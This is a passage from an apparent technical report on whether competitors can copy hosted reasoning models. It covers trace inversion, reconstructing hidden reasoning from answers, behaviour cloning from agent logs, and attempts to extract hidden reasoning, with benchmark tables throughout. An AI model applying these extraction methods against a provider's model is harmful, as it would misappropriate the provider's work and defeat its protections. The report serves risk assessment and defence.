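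In this theory, seeing the teacher's steps never makes the student worse off if the rules the student can learn include the teacher's. Altabaa and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when the student can produce the right answers but not the teacher's steps. A student trained to match both may then learn nothing useful, while one trained on the answers alone would succeed. A small model might be in this position when it imitates the long reasoning of a much larger one, and hiding the reasoning would then deprive it of very little. The theory also ignores computing time, since its student picks any rule that fits all the data.

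### Mistakes that build up over a long task

Agents act many times in one task, which creates a further difficulty. The student learns from situations the teacher reached, but a mistake may put it in a situation the teacher never reached, where it has no example to follow. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting penalty can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the student disagrees with the teacher on an average fraction ε of the steps in the teacher's records, and a bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, the extra penalty over T steps is at most T²ε.

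For the 40 steps of the billing task and an error rate of 1%, the possible outcomes are quite far apart:

- If the student recovers from every mistake at once, it makes 0.4 bad steps per task on average.
- If each step carries the same 1% risk and the first mistake ruins everything after it, about 7 of the 40 steps go wrong on average, although two-thirds of tasks still have no mistake at all.
- If all the mistakes fall on the first step, an average of 1% means a 40% chance of failure there, which ruins all 40 steps, so 16 go wrong on average. This is the full T²ε.

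*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The student attempts the task, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on these corrections along with the earlier data. The student's total error then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, as long as the expert could have recovered from the student's mistakes fairly quickly. A direct customer can ask the hosted model for such corrections, at least until the provider intervenes, but a buyer of finished logs can't.

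The squared growth turns out to be avoidable in many cases without the expert's help. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse a student trained with the logarithmic loss, the same sum that supervised fine-tuning minimises. They bound the difference between the student's and the expert's whole trajectories instead of adding up errors step by step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the student can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and it uses the same weights at every step (as language models do), its expected shortfall is at most

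8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded trajectories, Π is the set of behaviours the student could learn, and R is the most reward that one task can give. If the task is scored as a single pass or fail, R is 1 and the number of steps disappears from the formula. If every step earns a reward, R grows with the length of the task, and the value the formula gives grows only in proportion to that length.

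In one set of experiments, students that imitated an expert controlling a simulated walking figure or playing an Atari game did no worse on longer tasks. Students that had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order did worse as the sequences got longer, and measurements suggest that this was because the expert's behaviour became more complex.

Hosted models choose their actions partly at random, which weakens the guarantee. For a random expert, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories, so reducing it to a tenth can take 100 times as many trajectories instead of 10 times as many. The squared dependence on trajectory length can also return when every step earns a reward. The penalty is small if the expert's random choices hardly affect the result, as when it chooses which of two files to read first.

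The assumption that the student can represent the teacher's behaviour is harder to satisfy when the reasoning is hidden. A student that acts without writing out any reasoning may be unable to compute some of the teacher's actions, however much data it sees. Foster and colleagues show that this kind of error, measured per step, can still grow with the length of the task. Hidden reasoning can therefore be a greater obstacle on long tasks for a student that only copies actions, though much less so for one that has learned to reason for itself.

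### What changes with a real student

The learners in these theorems start with a list of candidate rules and no preference among them. But an imitator can start with gpt-oss or DeepSeek R1, which can already break down a problem, check a calculation and read an error message. In the formula at the start of this section, this means the student has its own version of p(z | x) before it sees any of the teacher's actions. Its training can then concentrate on the kinds of reasoning that the teacher's actions show it is missing.

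Altabaa and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much prior training could help. If it cuts a million plausible rules to a thousand, log |H| falls by half, and so does most of the data requirement. With visible steps, the requirement may fall further, because removing candidates can raise I(ε) but never lower it. The saving in computation could be larger still, since a student that often finds a workable approach by chance doesn't have to search blindly. But prior training helps only with what it covers, and a student may still lack a fact or method that the teacher used in its hidden reasoning and never mentioned.

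A competitor doesn't need the teacher's own reasoning either. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) counts a single wrong token anywhere in the chain as failure, but that stricter standard matters only to someone who wants a replica. Even assuming a single correct answer for each problem is too strict for a competing product, as Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a theorem that has several valid proofs. The companies that built the teachers had no stronger model's hidden reasoning to copy when they first trained models such as o1. They found useful reasoning through reinforcement learning, so a competitor with enough computing power and good enough tests can evidently do the same.

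Visible actions make the search easier because they divide a long chain of reasoning into shorter ones. In the 32-bit parity puzzle, suppose the learner sees a running total after every fourth secret bit, with the other three-quarters of the totals hidden. It then has to find four positions at a time, with at most 35,960 possibilities for each group, instead of all 16 at once, with 601 million. A computer can easily do four such searches. An agent that runs a test, reads the failure and changes course shows the learner something like these occasional totals, and each command also shows what the agent chose to check.

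In practice, hidden reasoning is spread unevenly across actions. If 9,000 of the billing agent's hidden tokens came before a single decision, a student model would have to supply the reasoning behind that decision itself. On a hard mathematics problem with a one-line answer, it would have to supply the entire solution. Hiding the reasoning should therefore protect that kind of work better than it protects routine software repair.

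## Testing a copy trained on answers and reasoning summaries

Researchers can train a particular student model on a hosted model's visible output and measure how much it gains, which theory alone doesn't settle. Most published experiments use simple records that contain a question, the hosted model's answer and sometimes a reasoning summary. The hosted model usually doesn't run commands or edit files in these tests.

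### Which students to compare

The experimenter takes several identical copies of a student model, trains each on a different version of the material, and gives them all the same test.

| Training material | What the score helps to measure |
|---|---|
| None | The ability the student already had |
| Teacher's answers | What the visible text teaches by itself |
| Answers and summaries | What the summaries add |
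| Answers with reconstructed reasoning | What trace inversion adds |
| Answers with the teacher's real reasoning | What the provider withholds by hiding it |
| A free open model's reasoning and answers | What the imitator could have had without the hosted model |

For the comparison with real reasoning, researchers use an open model as the teacher and pretend that its reasoning is hidden.

The untrained student and the student taught by a free model matter most for extraction risk, yet studies often leave one of them out. If the untrained score is missing, readers may credit the teacher with an ability the student had all along. The free model matters because an imitator who can get the same result from DeepSeek R1 has little reason to copy a hosted model. An assessor can turn these comparisons into two figures:

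share of the gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (teacher's score − untrained score)

advantage over a free teacher = score from the hosted model's output − score from the free model's output

Small differences in either figure may be noise. On a test of 500 problems, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of roughly 2.7 points. Training adds more variation. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one model three times on the same examples with different random seeds, and it scored 64.2%, 66.0% and 71.8%. Their other student models varied less, but an assessor should be wary of a gain of three or four points from a single run.

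### What imitation achieved in 2023

In the best-known early test, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*). Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation models' responses to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the training produced little or no improvement on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving.

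The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. For example, when ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. The raters were not specialists and often missed errors that were stated confidently.

Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Training on these raised the score of a student model with 13 billion weights from 20% to 27% on that test, closing about 64% of the gap to ChatGPT's 31%. Training the same student on the broad mix of conversations instead lowered its score from 20% to 15%.

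Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of imitating ChatGPT. Developers have since built them, and imitators who start from those models may have much less to teach, which weakens the paper's reassurance to providers. Newer studies also rely more on problems with checkable answers, where sounding confident doesn't help. The warning about training on visible answers alone has held up better, at least for student models that developers have already tuned well.

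### Trace inversion and its results

Zhang and colleagues tried to supply the missing reasoning. Their method has three stages:

1. A surrogate model with visible reasoning answers a set of questions. A second model, the inverter, learns to write the surrogate's reasoning from the question, the answer and, where available, a summary.
2. The inverter receives the hosted model's answers and writes plausible reasoning for each.
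3. The student learns to produce this reasoning followed by the hosted model's answer.

In the notation of the previous section, the inverter learns p(z | x, a), the probability of reasoning z given the question x and the answer a. It learns this from the surrogate, so its output is roughly the reasoning the surrogate might have generated if it had reached the hosted model's answer.

The researchers used 10,000 questions to train the inverter and sent another 10,000 to GPT-5.4 mini, a small hosted OpenAI model, for about $173. The students were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both already tuned to follow instructions. One surrogate was R1. The other, called small R1 below, was a much weaker model of 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

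The tests were MATH-500 (500 competition problems), JEEBench (mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). Each cell gives the percentage correct for Qwen, then Llama.

| Training material | MATH-500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 / 42.1 | 28.3 / 16.6 | 28.9 / 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 / 13.0 | 27.6 / 6.3 | 0.8 / 1.4 |
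| Its summaries and answers | 19.8 / 16.4 | 1.6 / 5.5 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| Inverted traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0 / 52.4 | 43.7 / 19.9 | 28.9 / 10.0 |
| The same, without summaries | 71.8 / 47.2 | 41.6 / 16.6 | 27.7 / 9.7 |
| Inverted traces, small R1 as surrogate | 73.2 / 48.3 | 31.6 / 16.8 | 25.6 / 10.2 |
| R1's own reasoning and answers | 72.2 / 59.6 | 43.7 / 23.8 | 33.2 / 9.8 |
| Small R1's own reasoning and answers | 63.2 / 48.8 | 19.7 / 11.3 | 22.9 / 9.1 |

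GPT-5.4 mini itself scored 91.4%, 85.1% and 66.9% on the three tests.

Inverted traces were clearly better training material than the visible text. Qwen scored 19.8% on MATH-500 after training on the visible text and 76.0% after training on inverted traces, but this comparison is misleading because Qwen scored 71.2% without either kind of training. Training on the best inverted traces closed 24% of the gap between the original Qwen and its teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, on MATH-500, leaving Qwen 15 points behind. It closed 27% of the gap on JEEBench, leaving Qwen 41 points behind, and none of it on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen remained 38 points behind.

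Qwen probably retained its mathematical ability even though its scores collapsed after training on summaries. Its coding score fell from 28.9% to exactly zero, which suggests that it had begun to imitate a response format that left no space for working through problems, or one that the test couldn't parse. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries can also be poor. In one published example, the summary of a vector problem mostly describes a plan and garbles its first step, while the full answer sets up the equations and solves them line by line.

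When the researchers used R1 as the teacher and had another model summarise its reasoning, adding summaries to the answers raised every score by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Summaries therefore don't always harm students, despite the very poor results with GPT-5.4 mini. Summaries also helped the inverter, and leaving them out lowered all six of its students' scores by 0.3 to 5.2 points. A provider that stops offering summaries can expect a modest benefit.

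### How much came from the hosted model

The comparison with R1 is much less favourable to trace inversion. Training on R1's reasoning, with no queries to GPT-5.4 mini, gave Qwen 72.2% on MATH-500 and the same 43.7% on JEEBench. Over the two students and three tests, inverted traces with summaries beat R1's reasoning twice, tied once and lost three times. The 3.8-point win on MATH-500 is only about 1.4 standard errors. Without summaries, the inverted traces lost all six comparisons, one by 0.1 points.

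R1, which an imitator could have downloaded, was already about as good as GPT-5.4 mini, scoring 91.6%, 87.1% and 74.9% on the same tests. Even small R1 scored 81.4% on MATH-500, well above what Qwen, a model several times larger, scored after training on inverted traces. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether this method would bring a free model closer to a hosted model that is far ahead of every free one.

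The results with small R1 come closer to answering that, because the teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, was much stronger than this surrogate. Inverted traces beat small R1's own reasoning in five of the six comparisons, including by 11.9 points for Qwen on JEEBench, so the teacher's answers evidently contributed something the surrogate couldn't supply. But Qwen finished only 3.3 points above its untrained score on JEEBench and 2.0 above on MATH-500, and its coding got worse.

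With R1 as the teacher, the researchers could measure the effect of hiding the reasoning. Training on R1's answers alone brought Qwen to 21.6% on JEEBench, while training on R1's real reasoning brought it to 43.7%. Traces inverted with small R1 as the surrogate brought it to 36.3% with summaries and 29.7% without, recovering about two-thirds and just over a third of the difference. This is decent evidence that hiding reasoning slows imitators but doesn't stop them. An inverter can also ignore visible reasoning that a provider has deliberately garbled, as long as the answers are correct.

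GPT-5.4 mini's answers were typically worked solutions, which already contain much of the method. These results probably overstate what an imitator could achieve with only a number, or a patch with no explanation, because the inverter would have far less to work from.

MATH-500 is also a doubtful test for Qwen2.5 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that a mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B, shown the first 60% of each question, could accurately fill in the rest for more than half of the questions, presumably because it had seen them in training. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their student had been tuned for this test. The JEEBench gains are better evidence of learning, and training on R1's free reasoning worked just as well on that test.

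With more queries, Qwen's scores rose on MATH-500 and JEEBench but declined slightly on LiveCodeBench. Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH-500 with 5,000 queries, below its untrained score, and 80.8% with 15,000. Its JEEBench score rose from 38.8% to 44.5%, but only 0.8 points of that gain came from the last 5,000 queries. The researchers didn't give the student taught by R1 the same increase in examples, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement required GPT-5.4 mini.

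### Reconstruction from final answers

Later methods don't use summaries. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained one inverter on reasoning from four open model families. For each question and answer, it learned to prefer the original reasoning over a substitute that another model had written. It also worked on models that weren't in its training data.

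A teacher's answers seem to carry some information about how it reasons. The researchers gave a judging model pairs of reconstructions of reasoning, one based on one model's answer to a problem and the other on a different model's answer to the same problem. When the final results agreed, the judge rated the first reconstruction closer to the first model's real reasoning 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal is weak, but it also appeared for a model family left out of the training.

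For a hosted teacher, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna. Their student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had received no instruction tuning.

| Training material | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Luna's answers | 42.8% | 23.4% |
| Luna's answers with reconstructed reasoning | 51.8% | 29.8% |

Training on answers alone improved the student, and reconstruction improved it more. Before training, however, the student scored only 0.2% on a four-option science test where guessing would give 25%, so it was evidently failing to answer in the expected form. Some of its improvement in mathematics may also have come from learning to answer in the expected form. None of the students in the wider study reached the guessing rate of 25% on GPQA, a harder four-option science test.

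The Luna experiment did not include a student trained on a free model's output, but the rest of the study allows a rough comparison. The same student scored 56.9% on GSM8K and 27.2% on MATH-500 when trained on real reasoning from Kimi, an open Chinese model. It scored 57.9% and 33.2%, both higher than with Luna, when trained on reasoning reconstructed from DeepSeek's answers. The imitator again had little to gain by using the hosted model.

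Shen and colleagues also retested trace inversion without summaries, using a different inverter and their own small student. The student scored between 13.4% and 17.0% on MATH-500, roughly the same as before training. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing better, but the result suggests that the original gains depend heavily on the set-up.

Coding results are also unsettled. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on 5,000 steps from coding-agent records. Wang kept the Claude Fable 5 answers the same and compared reasoning from the published records with reasoning reconstructed by an inverter trained to write like the Qwen family. Training on the reconstructed reasoning gave scores 3.7 and 7.1 points higher on two programming tests. Wang suggests that a student model learns more easily from a familiar style. Anthropic doesn't return raw reasoning,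 so the reasoning in the published records may have been summaries.

With answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, Wang got 59.2% and 60.1% from this method but 3.7% and 6.6% from trace inversion. This evidence is weak because Wang is a single author promoting a data service built on the method, ran each condition once, and did not test an untrained student or one trained on answers alone. On one test, the score of the student trained on the published reasoning also fell from 66.5% to 33.5% partway through training before recovering to 64.6%, a far larger swing than the 3.7-point advantage.

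In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe open-source software that automates reconstruction from final answers. They checked it on one MATH-500 problem and report no student scores, so the paper is evidence that such tools are becoming easier to use, but not that they work. They also tried three published methods of extracting hidden reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5, using a standard chat interface and one or two questions per method. None returned any reasoning.

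### The danger of reasoning towards a known answer

An inverter always has the answer when it writes the reasoning, and training on reasoning written this way can make a capable student model worse. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to 935 mathematics problems. For the first set, the prompt contained only the problem. For the second, it also contained the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that reached it. They kept only solutions with correct answers and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

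Before this training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. The copy trained on the solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the copy trained on the solutions written with the answer known scored 78.9%. On harder competition problems, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4% respectively. In a similar experiment with code, the copy trained on reasoning written towards a known solution scored about nine points lower than the other on both tests.

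Most of the harm came from the instruction. When the answer was visible but the instruction was neutral, the student lost about one point. The harmful solutions tended to state the answer early and then justify it, so a student that imitated them got less practice at finding an answer it didn't know.

Zhang's and Shen's groups trained their inverters on genuine reasoning, which may protect their student models from some of this. Zhang and colleagues found that students sometimes learned more from inverted traces than from R1's real ones, and thought this was because the inverted traces left out dead ends. However, their students were much weaker reasoners than Qwen3-8B. A student that already searches well may lose some of that ability when it trains on reasoning with the search removed, and neither group tested one that strong.

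An imitator who wanted to catch up with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would start from the best open model, not from Qwen2.5-7B. MATH-500 is useless for measuring such an attempt because Qwen3-8B, a small free model, already scores near the top. An assessor needs harder tests on which the hosted model still has a clear lead, and a student model strong enough that bad training material could make it worse.

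### Whether a student needs the whole trace

Some reasoning may leak even when a provider intends to hide it, so it matters how much of a trace a student model needs. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, trained student models on real traces from open models after cutting out part of the middle, typically about 20% of the tokens. The scores are averages over two mathematics tests and one science test.

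| Student | Full traces | Middle removed | Beginning only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.5% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% | 67.5% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% |

The gains from removing the middle of each trace are small, and one of the three tests has only 30 problems, so the safer conclusion is that the cut did no harm. The middle often contains repeated checks and abandoned attempts, which a student model may not need. Someone who obtained only the beginning and end of each trace could therefore have nearly all of its training value. But the method requires real traces, so a customer who sees only answers cannot use it.

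Other ways of shortening a trace can do more damage. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that, for web agents, reasoning cut off in mid-thought trained worse students than no reasoning at all. Hwang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 compress the full traces while keeping the essential content, and Qwen2.5-32B's average fell from 73.5% to 60.1%. A provider's summaries are similar rewrites, so a provider that must show customers some account of the reasoning probably gives away much less with a summary than with excerpts from the original.

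## Testing a copy trained on an agent's recorded actions

An imitator can learn more from an agent's log than from a question and its answer. In the billing task, the log records 40 situations, the agent's response to each, and what happened next. Several research groups have trained student models on such logs with the reasoning removed, and they disagree about how much removing it lowers the student's performance. Much of the disagreement probably arises because some students could still produce their own reasoning and others could not.

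### From a log to training examples

Training software cuts a trajectory into steps. For each step, the student receives the task and the earlier actions and observations, and learns to predict what the agent wrote next, so the billing task yields 40 examples. Researchers call this kind of imitation behaviour cloning.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that standard training gives every token of the agent's response the same weight, whether it belongs to a command or to filler. With 750 hidden tokens and 100 visible ones per step, about 88% of the training signal in a complete record of the billing task would concern the reasoning. A student trained only on the visible tokens gets a signal only about the agent's choices and has to work out the reasoning behind them itself.

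To measure what the teacher's reasoning contributes, researchers run an ablation in which they retrain the student on the same records without the reasoning and compare the scores. But a student trained only on actions may learn to act without reasoning first. A low score can then mean that the student lacks the teacher's reasoning, or only that it has stopped using its own.

### Web tasks with the reasoning removed

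Xing Han Lù and Siva Reddy ran such an ablation on web agents in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*. Gemini 3 Pro attempted 3,000 tasks on six self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a map, and then judged its own attempts. The researchers kept the 2,322 it judged successful, which averaged seven steps and gave 16,353 training examples. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, and tested it on 381 WebArena tasks that other people had written for the same websites.

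| Training material | WebArena tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Actions with visible reasoning | 41.5% |
| Actions only | 33.6% |
| Reasoning cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Reasoning cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |
| Actions with visible reasoning, teacher set to think more | 24.4% |

Training on the complete records raised the student's score by 10.5 percentage points. Removing the reasoning from the records cut that gain by 7.9 points, or about three quarters. The remaining 2.6 points amount to ten tasks out of 381, which could easily be chance. The teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 51.2% of the tasks, so the student closed 52% of the gap between them with the reasoning and 13% without it.

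Students trained on smaller sets of complete records, which include the reasoning, scored 32.0% with 285 trajectories and 37.0% with 715. Interpolating between those scores shows that 2,322 trajectories without reasoning were about as useful as 380 with it. An imitator may not be able to make up the difference by collecting more trajectories, because returns were already falling when the last 892 complete trajectories added only 1.3 points.

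The researchers removed text that Gemini wrote in its visible reply, about 1,000 characters per step. Its hidden reasoning was inaccessible throughout. A customer whose agent writes an explanation before each command is therefore closer to the 41.5% case than to the 33.6% one, even if the provider shows none of the hidden reasoning.

The 24.4% result came from giving the teacher a larger thinking budget. Its visible reasoning did not get longer, and Lù and Reddy suspect that Gemini reasoned more internally and output only conclusions. They also consider two other reasons why less thinking produced better training data: concise reasoning may be easier to learn from, and the teacher may overthink. The teacher's success rate was 3 to 12 points lower on every website with the larger budget, which is evidence of overthinking. But this can't explain much of the student's loss, because the researchers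 discarded failed attempts and still had 15,351 examples from the larger budget. A student trained on a third as many examples scored 37.0%.

Missing information doesn't fully explain the result either. If the student had merely learned nothing from the visible text, it should have scored about as well as one trained on actions only, but it scored nine points lower. Text that states conclusions without the steps behind them may mislead a student, much as the truncated reasoning did. No one has tested this directly, and the nine-point gap comes from one configuration of one teacher, so it would be risky for a provider to rely on longer hidden thinking as a defence.

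The study has other limits. All its students were Qwen models trained by supervised fine-tuning, and a serious competitor could collect more than the few thousand trajectories the study used. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger free model, also scored 41.5% without training on Gemini's trajectories.

### Students that keep their own reasoning

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) ran the closest test of actions-only access to date in *CoT-Proxy*. They left an empty space in each training example where the student would normally reason, and scored the student only on the action that followed. At test time they let the student fill the space with its own reasoning before every action. To limit damage to the student's other abilities, they mixed in some of its own earlier answers to unrelated questions and penalised it for drifting away from them. They also removed the teacher's visible remarks, so the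 actions-only records contained only commands and observations.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 32 billion weights. The teachers were Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with visible reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI hosts. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate everyday applications, and in SWE-bench Verified, it repairs real software faults. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed by the smaller student, then the larger.

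| Training material | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 / 11.5 | 2.7 / 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B's actions and reasoning | 29.2 / 27.8 | 3.9 / 21.1 |
| Its actions only | 17.9 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 14.3 |
| Its actions with short summaries | 34.5 / 29.8 | 15.1 / 21.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna's actions only | 35.1 / 44.4 | 18.0 / 27.8 |
| Its actions with reasoning summaries | 48.2 / 59.1 | 27.8 / 35.2 |

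On AppWorld, training on the open teacher's actions alone gave the smaller student 48% of the gain it got from complete records, and the larger student 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger student got 56%. These shares are much higher than the quarter of the gain that remained in the web experiment. The 85% somewhat overstates the value of actions alone, because the larger student wrote at length after training on full reasoning and used up its text allowance in 35% of its AppWorld attempts, compared with 7% after training on actions.

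On AppWorld, students trained only on Luna's commands outperformed students trained on the commands and full reasoning of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, by 5.9 points for the smaller student and 16.6 for the larger. Each teacher supplied 270 trajectories. In the question-and-answer experiments, by contrast, an imitator had little to gain from using a hosted model. The SWE-bench comparison is less fair, since the researchers collected 2,970 successful trajectories from Luna and only 250 from the open model, and ran the Luna version once.

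An imitator might still do as well by training on the output of a better free model. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) generated 13,500 trajectories with the open model GLM-5.1, which both acted as the agent and simulated the applications. The paper reports gains of up to 50.0% on AppWorld for student models of up to 14 billion weights that had never trained on it. The student models and the amount of data were different, so the two sets of gains aren't directly comparable, but the result makes it doubtful that Luna's advantage would hold against the best free training data.

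The students also scored far below Luna, which completed 89.3% of AppWorld tasks and 88.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. When trained on actions alone, the larger student closed 42% of the gap with Luna on AppWorld and 27% on SWE-bench Verified.

Adding OpenAI's reasoning summaries raised the scores by another 7 to 15 points, a larger effect than the earlier experiments on single questions suggested. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, saw performance collapse when they trained students directly on summaries. In the agent experiment, the summary sat outside the student's reasoning space, so the student could use it as an explanation of the action without learning to reason in summaries. Withholding summaries therefore looks like a worthwhile precaution for an agent service.

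Kopiczko and colleagues think that agents often fail long tasks because of poor execution rather than poor reasoning. If so, a student that already reasons well mostly needs to learn what to do, which it can learn from the teacher's actions. Part of the gain may also come from familiarity with the test environments, since the untrained students completed very few tasks in either one.

### Household tasks and very short thoughts

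The effect is smaller in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as putting soap on a sink. In *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a student model with 340 million weights from a GPT-2 teacher with 1.5 billion weights. The student completed 49.5% of tasks when training scored only its actions, 52.7% when it scored only its reasoning, and 56.3% when it scored both. A second table in the paper gives 52.7% for actions and 53.4% for reasoning in what appears to be the same comparison, so the true difference between training on actions and training on reasoning may be anywhere from about one to three points.

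The reasoning in these records was under 20 tokens long and often stated the next command, for example that the teacher would pick up the tray. Training a copy on the reasoning therefore teaches it nearly the same thing as training it on the commands. A web agent's 1,000 characters of reasoning, however, can include a comparison of several options, which the click doesn't reveal.

The experiment also gave the student more information than a customer who sees only actions would have. In the actions-only version, the researchers stopped scoring the reasoning but left it in the text the student read. They also trained on the teacher's token probabilities, which hosted models withhold. The 49.5% result is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a customer could achieve from a log of actions.

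In another ALFWorld experiment, leaving out the reasoning did no harm. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) used a critic model to correct an agent's actions. The agent completed 24.6% of tasks before training, 43.2% after training on the corrected actions with matching reasoning, and 45.7% after training on the actions alone. On less familiar tasks, it completed 42.9% with reasoning and 43.4% without. The differences between the two training methods are small, and the critic had rewritten the reasoning to support an action it had already chosen. Reasoning of this kind harmed students in the experiments by Lee, Lee and colleagues. The result is therefore stronger evidence that poorly reconstructed reasoning doesn't help training than that the agent's real reasoning wouldn't.

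### People, games and robots

Human behaviour is an extreme case of hidden reasoning, because a log of a person's clicks never includes the thoughts behind them. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) trained models to predict the actions of real online shoppers. Qwen2.5-7B reached an F1 score of 26.92% when trained on actions alone, and 33.86% when the training data also included reasoning that a model had made up afterwards to fit the clicks. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases the model finds. Invented reasoning can therefore help even when the real reasoning is unknown. But the study tested how well models predict a shopper's next click, which is only weak evidence of how well they could copy a skill.

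In games and robot control, actions have long been the only output available to copy. A policy is a rule that maps the current situation to an action, and reinforcement learning often produces one as a neural network that writes no text. Behzadan and Hsu (2019) showed in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* that an attacker could replicate such a policy by observing its actions and training a copy on them. They then used the copy to develop attacks on the original.

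*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) proved that extracting a policy is formally the same problem as imitation learning if the attacker searches among the same kinds of policy. In that case, any improvement in imitation learning also improves extraction. The attacker collects situations and the agent's actions in them, trains an imitator on this data, and repeats both steps until the copy is good enough.

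These results apply only partly to language-model agents. A game-playing network typically maps the screen to a joystick movement in one short computation, so there is no z between x and a in the notation used earlier. A student network of similar size can perform the same computation. An agent that writes 9,000 tokens before a command has done more work than a student of similar size could do in a single pass.

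*AgentDistill* (2025) describes DeDer, a method that turns a language model's reasoning into pairs of situations and actions and trains a small robot controller on them. The controller acts without producing text. But DeDer's developers have the language model's reasoning when they prepare the data, so this doesn't show that an outsider could train such a controller from a log of actions alone.

### Rebuilding the steps from finished work

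Someone who receives only a finished patch has no trajectory to imitate, but may be able to construct one from the patch. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) constructed trajectories from human developers' published fixes for about 1,800 real software bugs.

1. Starting from the known repair, a model worked backwards to list what a programmer would have had to find out or do first, such as which file was at fault or how the program behaved when it ran. The median list had 18 entries.
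2. An open model that could not see the repair worked forwards on the same fault, ten steps at a time. The software could rewrite one of those steps to steer it towards an entry it had missed.
3. A check rejected any rewritten step that mentioned a file or made a claim that the record did not yet support. The software kept the shortest stretch that made enough progress, and discarded the whole trajectory if its final patch failed the tests.

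A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified after training on these trajectories, compared with 39.6% after training on the successful attempts of the open teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B. When the two training sets had the same number of trajectories, the advantage was only 2.8 points, which could be noise, so most of the gain came with the extra trajectories. The teacher had failed to fix 70% of the training bugs unaided, and the known fixes made it possible to build usable examples for many of those.

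This matters for extraction even though no hosted model was involved, because a hosted model's patches could take the place of the human repairs. Those patches would be most useful for faults that free models can't fix and that have no public repair. A finished patch also seems to contain most of what a solver needs. When the researchers showed an open model the full list of prerequisites for each fault, its success rate rose from around a third to at least 94%.

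The method checks for unsupported claims to guard against reasoning towards a known answer. Without this check, the student's score fell from 50.4% to 43.2%. The imitator also needs the original code, a working environment and tests for every fault. A client who receives a consultancy's written report has none of these, and would find it far harder to rebuild the work behind it.

### Conditions that favour learning from actions

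An imitator has less to reconstruct when the agent takes short steps, because less hidden reasoning lies between actions. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this by training models on their own successful actions with the reasoning removed. Each model instead got four rounds of internal computation that produce no text, and learned to use them in whatever way led to the recorded action. On a test of calling software tools, average accuracy rose from 86.1% to 88.8%, while the text written fell from 760 tokens to 87. On search questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 42.7% to 40.5% for the larger of two models.

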